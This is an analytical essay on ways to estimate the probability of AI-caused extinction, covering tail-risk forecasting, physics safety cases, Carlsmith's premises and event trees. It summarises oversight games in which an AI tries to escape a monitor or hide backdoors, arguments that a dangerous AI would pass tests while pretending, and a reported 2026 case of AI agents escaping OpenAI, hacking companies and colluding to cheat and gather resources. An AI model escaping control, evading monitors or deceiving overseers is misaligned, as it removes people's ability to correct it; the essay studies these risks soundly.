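They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. With 900 test queries, 86% of their forecasts for 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real users change their behaviour, especially those trying to get around a model's safeguards.

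Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast has three main sources of error, even when the queries come from the same source. Chance variation in the riskiest test queries usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. The true pattern may not be a straight line, which can push the forecast either way. Rare kinds of query that are missing from the test make the forecast too low. If one query in a hundred million is of an especially dangerous kind, a million test queries will probably include none, but ten billion queries from the public will include about a hundred.

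These errors also occur with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic that users had sent to a chatbot, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. No method that uses only common prompts can fix this if those prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the models instead of the method, training them so that their worst failures fell closer to the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold, and the model became much less likely to reveal the password. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error about threefold. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one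 trial without the safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The models they trained were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most of the tasks were artificial.

### From a bad output to a catastrophe

A good forecast of bad outputs is still a long way from a probability of extinction. If each of n queries independently has a chance p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is

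1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a billion, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 63% for a billion queries and 99.995% for ten billion. But most such answers cause no harm. In many of the tests by Jones and colleagues, the failure was a particular sentence about making a dangerous substance. For that sentence to contribute to a catastrophe, somebody would have to act on it, obtain the materials, succeed and avoid being stopped, and the substance would have to be capable of killing on that scale.

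Suppose a model gives 100 seriously harmful answers a year. If each has a 1 in a million chance of leading to a catastrophe, the annual risk is about 1 in 10,000. If each has a 1 in 10 billion chance, it is about 1 in 100 million. Better testing can make the figure of 100 more accurate, but it doesn't measure the chance that a harmful answer leads to a catastrophe, which is the only input that differs between these two estimates.

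The multiplication also assumes that the failures are independent. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one could affect a large part of the economy at once. Human employees also make mistakes, but a single update can't introduce the same fault into all of them, as it can with copies of a model. Many copies failing together might cause a disaster that the same number of separate failures would not.

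Loss of control is even harder to predict from single answers, because an AI system would probably have to carry out a plan over many steps. Jones and colleagues tested for power-seeking and attempts to avoid shutdown using written questions with two possible answers. They caution that a model's choices on such questions might not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

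## Deriving the risk from theory

Since neither past cases nor smaller harms give a reliable rate for AI extinction, some researchers have tried to derive the risk from a theory of how it would happen. In principle, this method works even for something that has never happened. Physicists used it to judge whether the first atomic bomb, and later some particle colliders, might destroy the world. They made mistakes even though their theories were far better than any that exist for AI.

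### What a deduction needs

A simplified version of "The Six Napoleons", the Sherlock Holmes story that Narayanan and Kapoor use, shows where the two-thirds comes from. A thief knows that a jewel is inside one of three identical busts, and he will break them in a fixed order until he finds it. A detective who waits beside the second bust will catch him unless the jewel was in the first, so the detective has a two-thirds chance of catching him.

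This requires a complete list of the places the jewel could be and a weight for each. The weights are equal only because nothing distinguishes the busts. If a clue made the first bust 80% likely to hold the jewel, the detective's chance would fall to 20%, even though the list would be the same.

For AI, the list might contain all the goals that a very capable system could end up with. People who expect disaster often point out that few of those goals would leave room for humans. Suppose they are right, and only 1 possible goal in 1,000 is safe. If training picked a goal at random, the system would be unsafe 99.9% of the time. But developers design training to favour some goals over others. If it makes each safe goal 10,000 times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance of an unsafe goal is

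999 / (999 + 10,000) ≈ 9%

If it makes safe goals only ten times as likely, the chance is still 99%. Nobody has measured this factor, and counting goals does not reveal it.

### The atmosphere and the colliders

Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world. The reaction would keep going only if it produced energy faster than the hot air radiated it away. The physicists compared the two rates and, where they were unsure of a value, chose the more dangerous one.

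Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the 1946 report that summarised their calculations. The report concluded that the losses always exceed the gains, and that only bombs much larger than those then being considered could produce the temperatures in question.

The report gives no probability of catastrophe, but a famous figure became associated with it. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis in the analysis for such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head"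 and that it was "far, far too large".

Later sources also report the figure differently. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives one in three million, about a tenth of Kent's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, ten times Kent's figure.

Physicists calculated the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes atomic nuclei together at Brookhaven in New York. People worried that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and the Moon and stars have survived them. One group used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the risk was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years.

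That is an upper limit, and the true risk could be zero. But the group also wrote that its result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. Kent points out that this is wrong, because a limit of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to about 1 over 50 million decades, so the result would be consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point. Another group's limits for the ten years ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on how cautious its assumptions were. In its first draft, that group described some even weaker limits as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but it removed the reassurance after Kent objected.

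The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva used several arguments, each of which would matter only if the one before it failed. The main fear was that the LHC would create a tiny black hole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe how two physicists answered it:

- Several different physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once.
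- If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have got stuck inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
- If black holes were stable and also lost their charge, those able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The physicists gave no probability and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ord and his co-authors admired the layered structure but did not think it settled the matter.

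### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Suppose a safety report calculates that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the risk if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability a reader wants is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Say the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

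P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Reducing the calculated risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion would change almost nothing.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if papers in all journals received as much scrutiny as those in the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. One of the RHIC calculations took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

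Ord and his colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation from errors in the model and errors in the theory behind it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a model error. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was incomplete, since nobody knew about radioactive heating at the time.

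The RHIC safety argument was also flawed, because it did not account for the bias in what survivors can observe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this bias five years after the collider started running, using a calculation based on when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can therefore still have a true conclusion, which is why P(X|not A) matters as much as the chance of a flaw.

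Ord and his colleagues asked how low the chance of a flaw in the LHC's safety case, and the chance of disaster given a flaw, would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths out of a population of 6.5 billion, the risk of disaster has to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for such confidence and wanted more work on the question. Independent arguments help, because if two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million.

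The same correction pulls very high estimates down. Suppose a theory implies a 99% chance of extinction once someone builds superintelligence. A person who thinks the theory is 60% likely to be sound, and puts the risk at 5% if it isn't, should believe

0.99 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 61%

Someone who thinks the theory is only 20% likely to be sound would estimate the risk at 24%. That estimate depends far more on their confidence in the theory than on the 99% the theory implies.

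Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so anyone who makes the correction is partly guessing. I think that's also true of colliders, but a bad guess there might mean that the risk is one in a million instead of one in a billion, while a bad guess about AI can move the answer from 24% to 61%.

### The Compton constant

Engels, Tegmark and colleagues at MIT named the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control the Compton constant. The name is a poor choice given Bethe's account of Compton's number, but they do offer a model, which most people who give a p(doom) do not.

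They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is a trusted AI, and a usually more capable AI called Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Each has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

This is 50% when the ratings are equal and 9% when the Guard is 400 points behind. The researchers had language models play four such games against each other, then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models.

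In the scheme they study, a trusted model checks one slightly more capable than itself, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next, and every check has to succeed. For example, suppose that the Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game when it and its opponent are equally capable, that each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill, and that the target is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. A single check succeeds 9% of the time. Two checks with 400-point jumps both succeed 25% of the time, four smaller ones all succeed 33% of the time, and eight 27%. Each check is more likely to succeed when the jump is smaller, but adding checks also adds chances to fail, which is why eight do worse than four.

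Applied to the four games, with a target 400 points more capable than the first Guard, the method gives these results:

| Game | The Guard's task | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

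Debate looks best mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In Wargames, another language model narrates the story and decides whether the AI has escaped. This model reused some plot elements, and in 12% of the transcripts the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma. Engels and his co-authors acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. They assume that the fitted lines continue for stronger models and that success at one check is independent of success at the next.

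The paper gives no value of the Compton constant for a real superintelligence, but Tegmark gave one to The Guardian, saying he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The article doesn't show the calculation. The figure is close to the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, but those apply to a 400-point gap, and a larger gap would produce more failures. The games provide no estimate of how large the gap will be when someone builds a superintelligence.

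A more basic limitation is that the researchers told Houdini to cheat, so the games measure only its ability to do so. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Tegmark helped to produce, distinguishes an AI system's ability to undermine control from its propensity, meaning how often and why it would do so. If oversight fails 90% of the time against a system that is trying to escape, the risk of escape is 4.5% when there is a 5% chance that the system would try, and 72% when there is an 80% chance.

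Engels and his colleagues also consider what happens if people have to pass the same test repeatedly. With one test a year and a 10% chance of permanently losing control at each, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 6.6 years. With a 1% chance, it takes 69 years. Both figures assume that the risk at each test stays the same, although the systems and the methods of oversight will change.

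### Predicting the outcome without the path

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that a detailed model is unnecessary. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that we can predict how a conflict with superintelligence would end even if we can't predict how it would unfold. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement of the case co-written by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the example of Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Anyone playing such a program could have predicted that they would lose without predicting its moves.

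The argument for applying this to AI and humanity is roughly as follows. Human intelligence is not a natural upper limit, and AI has often gone quickly from worse than the best humans to far better. A system that can complete long and difficult projects has to keep working toward a result when things go wrong, so in practice it will behave as if it has goals. Developers shape those goals only indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, including goals that would be disastrous once the system has more power. For nearly all of these goals, more resources are useful and being switched off is a setback, so humans are an obstacle. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals escapes human control, nobody can correct the mistake and try again.

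Bensinger and his co-authors conclude that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", though they think governments could prevent it. Soares has also given an estimate that takes politics into account. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

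Events in 2026 gave the argument some support. On the first anniversary of the book, in a post with the same title, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These events make it hard to maintain that AI systems only do what their developers want, but they don't show how often a far more capable system would do such things, or whether it would go as far as killing people.

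The mathematician Timothy Gowers has changed his mind about part of this. In January 2025 he argued to Yudkowsky that an AI could want to kill us only if it had wants at all, which he doubted. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now considers those objections the kind that people think of first and that others answered years ago. He found the book better than he had expected, but says he is "far too uncertain" to try to persuade anyone of a particular position. He has joined the advisory panel of a new institute that aims to have mathematicians build a better theoretical foundation for the subject.

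His old argument would also have been a deduction, with the conclusion that the risk is roughly zero. Someone who is 90% sure that the argument holds, and who puts the risk at 20% if it fails, should give a p(doom) of 2%.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that predictions of AI doom cannot be falsified. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and wrote the essay in reply to people who say their work will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. Their complaint still deserves an answer, because if a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a safe system passes a given test 99% of the time and a dangerous one that is pretending passes it 95% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.96, so someone who starts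 with a 90% probability that the system is dangerous will still be at 89.6%.

The theory could still be true, since a system that was pretending would pass. But behaviour alone can't justify much confidence either way, so the very high figures have to come from the reasoning itself. I find the reasoning weakest where it moves from "many goals would fit the training" to "training will very probably produce a bad one", because that step requires knowing how likely training is to produce each goal, which nobody has measured. The Go comparison assumes that a superintelligence would be trying to beat us, as a Go program certainly tries to beat its opponent, but people disagree about whether it would.

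The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrusted AI systems, considers the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience. Shlegeris still thinks the book leaves out critical counterarguments.

### What a theory of AI risk would need

The largest gap is the lack of a measured link between how people train a system and what it ends up pursuing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored the available studies on whether their tests measure what they claim to, cover enough of it, and carry over to real settings. It rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak, but attributed that rating to immature tests and warned against taking it to mean that the risk is low.

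Researchers could begin to fill the gap by training many models in different ways, writing down in advance what each will pursue in unfamiliar situations, and then checking. If their predictions kept succeeding as the models became more capable, they would have something like the weights in the Holmes example. As another improvement, Engels and his colleagues suggest training models to be adversarial over time instead of instructing them to play a part. Researchers would still have to extend any such result to systems more capable than those tested, and a system may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

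A theory would also have to cover how people respond. A company might catch an escaping system in an hour or in a month, and a government might shut down a data centre or decide to wait. There are a few relevant observations, such as the OpenAI case, in which agents were breaking loose in May and the company first disclosed it at the end of July. Data on such delays would help to estimate how quickly companies react to small escapes, though perhaps not to one that threatened everybody. Forecasts can also change the response. A widely believed p(doom) of 50% might lead governments to stop the work it referred to, whereas an asteroid's path doesn't depend on what astronomers publish about it.

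An argument can justify an extreme probability without a full model. The Manhattan Project physicists argued that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and their reasoning was persuasive because the reaction still died out when they assumed the worst about nitrogen. No comparable argument about AI exists for either extreme. An argument for near-certain extinction would have to hold even if training worked well and governments reacted quickly, and one for near-zero risk would have to hold even if training worked badly and nobody reacted.

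An argument can limit a person's estimate of the risk even if they doubt that it is sound. Anyone who gives the Yudkowsky–Soares argument a 10% chance of being sound, and agrees that it would make extinction 95% likely, has to put the risk from superintelligence built with current methods at 9.5% or more. To stay below 1%, they would need to be about 99% sure that the argument fails. Likewise, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would be harmless can't put the risk above 90%. For someone as unsure as Gowers, these limits exclude the most extreme estimates but leave a very wide range.

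## Breaking the event into steps

One way to estimate the probability of extinction from AI without relying on a single theory is to divide the path to disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Engineers assess nuclear reactors this way, and one of the best-known detailed estimates of the risk from AI uses the same approach. But people who have applied it to much the same list of steps have reached final probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

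### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree, like the one for nuclear war by false alarm, starts from the disaster and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure and works forward. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 10,000, and the containment building then leaks 1 time in 10. The branch on which all three happen has a probability of

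1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 100 million a year

An engineer might get the 1 in 10,000 from a fault tree. Suppose the emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails 1 time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in a million. But if they share a power supply that fails 1 time in 10,000, the cooling fails about a hundred times as often. An engineer who overlooked the power supply would put the risk of a leak at 1 in 10 billion a year.

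*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees. The method suits reactors because engineers can list the parts and the ways each one fails. Jackson and colleagues say that engineers cannot do this for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities, work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. A tree in effect assigns zero probability to any failure left out of it.

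### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) follows one branch of such a tree. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divided a route to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
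|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
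| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explained each figure. He left a 20% chance that there would not be strong incentives to build AI that plans and understands power, because collections of specialised programs might do the same work without either ability. He put the fifth premise at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the defeat of humanity.

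He rounded the total to 5% and called it "highly-unstable". Trying low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%. The updated report gives no new figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell which of them he changed. Small changes would be enough to reach 10%, since 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to about 10%.

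Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own estimates. It published reviews by twelve of them, half of whom put the total at 2% or less. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, 0.00002%, and Nate Soares, who used fewer steps, gave the highest, more than 77%. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, later asked a group of them to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table compares the superforecasters' answers with those of Carlsmith, Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster.

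| Step | Thorstad | Superforecasters (median) | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems are possible | 75% | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 20% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 0.1% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| Humanity loses power | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 98% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
| Product of the steps | 0.00002% | 0.2% | 5% | 44% |
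| Stated total | 0.00002% | 1% | 5% | 65% |

Comparing the estimates step by step is more informative than any of the totals. Thorstad and Kokotajlo nearly agree on whether people will be able to build the systems. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is and whether AI could defeat humanity, so those are the questions where more evidence would help. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three steps and much lower ones for the rest. As Carlsmith points out, their 40% for the last step is partly a view about ethics, because it depends on whether a future run by AI would be bad.

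The bottom two rows should match, but for the superforecasters and Kokotajlo they don't. Part of the superforecasters' gap may come from using medians, since multiplying a group's median answers doesn't generally give the median of its members' totals. That can't explain Kokotajlo's gap, because his figures come from one person. He suspected that the multiplication itself was misleading.

### Three ways the product goes wrong

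Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them is valid even if the steps depend on one another. But he warned that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true and to revise their beliefs accordingly.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it's hard, each of three steps toward disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it's easy, each has a 10% chance. A forecaster who considers each step by itself will say 50% every time, and the product is 12.5%. The correct total is

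(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5%

To reach about 36% by multiplying, the forecaster would have to give the three steps probabilities of 50%, 82% and 89%. The probabilities rise because each step that happens is a sign that AI is hard to control, which makes the next step more likely.

Dependence can also lower the overall probability. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into banning the systems that caused it, which would make the next step less likely. But if such a disaster happens, governments have probably ignored smaller ones, which suggests the next step is more likely. Carlsmith discusses both effects, and it isn't obvious which is stronger.

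The number of steps also affects the estimate, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give a six-step disaster more than 53%, or a twelve-step disaster more than 28%, even if every step is almost sure to happen. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, since he had grown used to the longer version. He also noted that a short list can hide necessary steps.

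Soares objected that the argument is backwards, because survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival requires six successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, humanity survives only 26% of the time. Both framings are legitimate, and they would give the same answer if people's probabilities were consistent. Forecasters can therefore check their estimates by calculating the risk both ways and, if the answers differ, looking for the step that causes the difference.

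The remaining bias can only make the total too low, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody could build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noticed that Carlsmith treated the probability of his six-premise scenario as roughly equal to the total probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. The final report calls the product a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two. Even then, the estimate doesn't cover all existential risk from AI, because it excludes catastrophes caused by people misusing AI that obeys them.

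### Whether uncertainty makes the risk smaller

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist, argues that the usual way of multiplying steps overstates the risk. The author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumes artificial general intelligence will be invented. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7%. The author then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. The geometric mean of the results, which the essay gives as its best estimate, was 1.6%.

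The same pattern appears in a small example with three steps, each of which has a chance of either 10% or 90%. The two values are equally likely, and each step's value is independent of the others.

| Steps with a 90% chance | Share of cases | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0.1% |

Half of the cases have a risk below 1%, because one or two low probabilities are enough to make the product small and no high probability can make up for them. The geometric mean is about 3%. The uncertainty spreads the results out but leaves their arithmetic mean at 12.5%, the product of the three 50% averages.

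The essay took its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of seeing nobody. The spread matters there because the aim is to estimate the probability of zero civilisations. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe instead calls for the arithmetic mean, as with competing reference classes.

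One critic made the point with a bet. Say you have either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and can't tell which. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. Your overall chance is 25%, so you gain $5 on average and should accept. The geometric mean (calculated from odds, as in the essay) is about 9%, and using it would lead you to wrongly refuse.

The critic put the arithmetic mean of the essay's simulations at 9.65%, six times the headline figure. But independent draws should give a mean near 18.7%, so either one of these figures is wrong or the simulation treated some step differently.

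The author replied that the spread matters more than the choice of average, since a shop that stocked trousers for the average number of human legs, slightly below two, would sell none. Finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world would be useful, but the same 10% risk can be described as an even chance of 1% and 19%, or as a 90% chance of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 99.1%. Under the second description, we probably live in a low-risk world, but that is much less reassuring than it sounds because the overall risk is still 10%. The spread in the essay also measures disagreement among 42 people, which may not match anything research could discover about AI.

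Mixing different people's answers also removes any correlation between the answers to different steps. If people who expect alignment to be hard also expect humanity to lose control, drawing their answers separately makes the most pessimistic combinations less common. The respondents' direct estimates of the total probability averaged 23.2%, somewhat above the 18.7% obtained by multiplying the steps.

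### From catastrophe to extinction

Even if we accept Carlsmith's 5%, it isn't a probability of extinction, since people could lose power permanently and live on. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three outcomes: the death of all humans, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a permanent loss of human influence. They treat all three as existential and write the total as

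P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

"Catastrophe" here means damage on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if it happens. The last term covers, for example, people who hand decisions to AI one after another until they can't take any of them back. The equation follows from the rules of probability, and the paper gives no numbers for it.

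Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, Q is 90%, and the chance of losing power gradually is 2%. The existential risk is then (10% × 10%) + 2% = 3%. For extinction alone, Q becomes the chance that at least some people survive a catastrophe. If that chance is 99%, and extinction happens only through a catastrophe, the risk of extinction is 10% × 1% = 0.1%, a thirtieth of the existential risk.

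A team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined this last step. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team tried to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The researchers assumed that an AI was trying to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed with nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate.

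They thought nuclear weapons would most likely fail to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads, it could not irradiate all the farmland or produce as much ash as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. They found diseases more plausible. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995%. They concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

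Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since some people could move toward the poles. But industry can already make much more powerful greenhouse gases that last for centuries. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the intention to do so, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Multiplying a probability for each would repeat the mistakes above, because a system capable enough to take over chemical plants would probably also be good at persuasion.

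The study gives a good reason not to treat every global catastrophe as extinction. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might use methods the team did not consider. Vermeer also says none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that an AI could kill everyone while pursuing some other goal. The team did not estimate how likely any of this is, so the value of Q remains a matter of judgement.

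### Newer ways to build the tree

Researchers have started to adapt these methods to AI, mainly for harms well short of extinction. Jackson and colleagues review several of them. In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others proposed probabilistic risk assessment for AI, which replaces the engineer's list of parts with a list of a system's features, such as its abilities, knowledge and the tools it can use. Assessors trace how each feature could lead to harm, then work backward from possible harms as a check. They report a range for each risk instead of a single probability.

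Scenario-based estimation, from a group led by Malcolm Murray, begins with a specific type of attack. An analyst estimates how often people attempt it, how likely they are to complete every step, and how much damage a successful attack does. If criminals attempt a cyberattack 10 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500 million of damage each time they succeed, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 15 and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $225 million. Experts estimate these increases from AI systems' scores on tests of hacking skill. The analyst then runs the calculation many times with different values to show how uncertain the result is.

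According to Jackson and colleagues, most such models assume that the inputs are independent, even though an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. The number of pairs of inputs that might be related grows from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

A Bayesian network can include these relationships. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. In the three-step example, an analyst would add a box for "AI is hard to control" and draw arrows from it to each step. If the first step then happened, the network's probability that AI is hard to control would rise from 50% to 90%, and its probability for the next step would rise from 50% to 82%. People find this adjustment difficult to make in their heads.

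A network also requires many more estimates. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. A standard network can't contain loops, so it doesn't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Because experts are scarce, some researchers have asked language models to supply the estimates, so they are relying on the kind of system whose risk they are trying to measure.

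All of these methods need a list of things that could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend that list. The paper divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. One team would write detailed scenarios, moving disasters from the third group into the second. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would estimate each scenario's probability and cost. Officials would combine the results, and the process would repeat.

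The proposal has a precedent in terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. An insurer can answer by looking up which of its customers are inside the affected area. But the request quoted in the paper covers only the losses and assumes the bomb goes off, while for AI extinction the hard part is estimating the probability. Underwriters normally estimate probabilities from past claims, and there are none for AI extinction.

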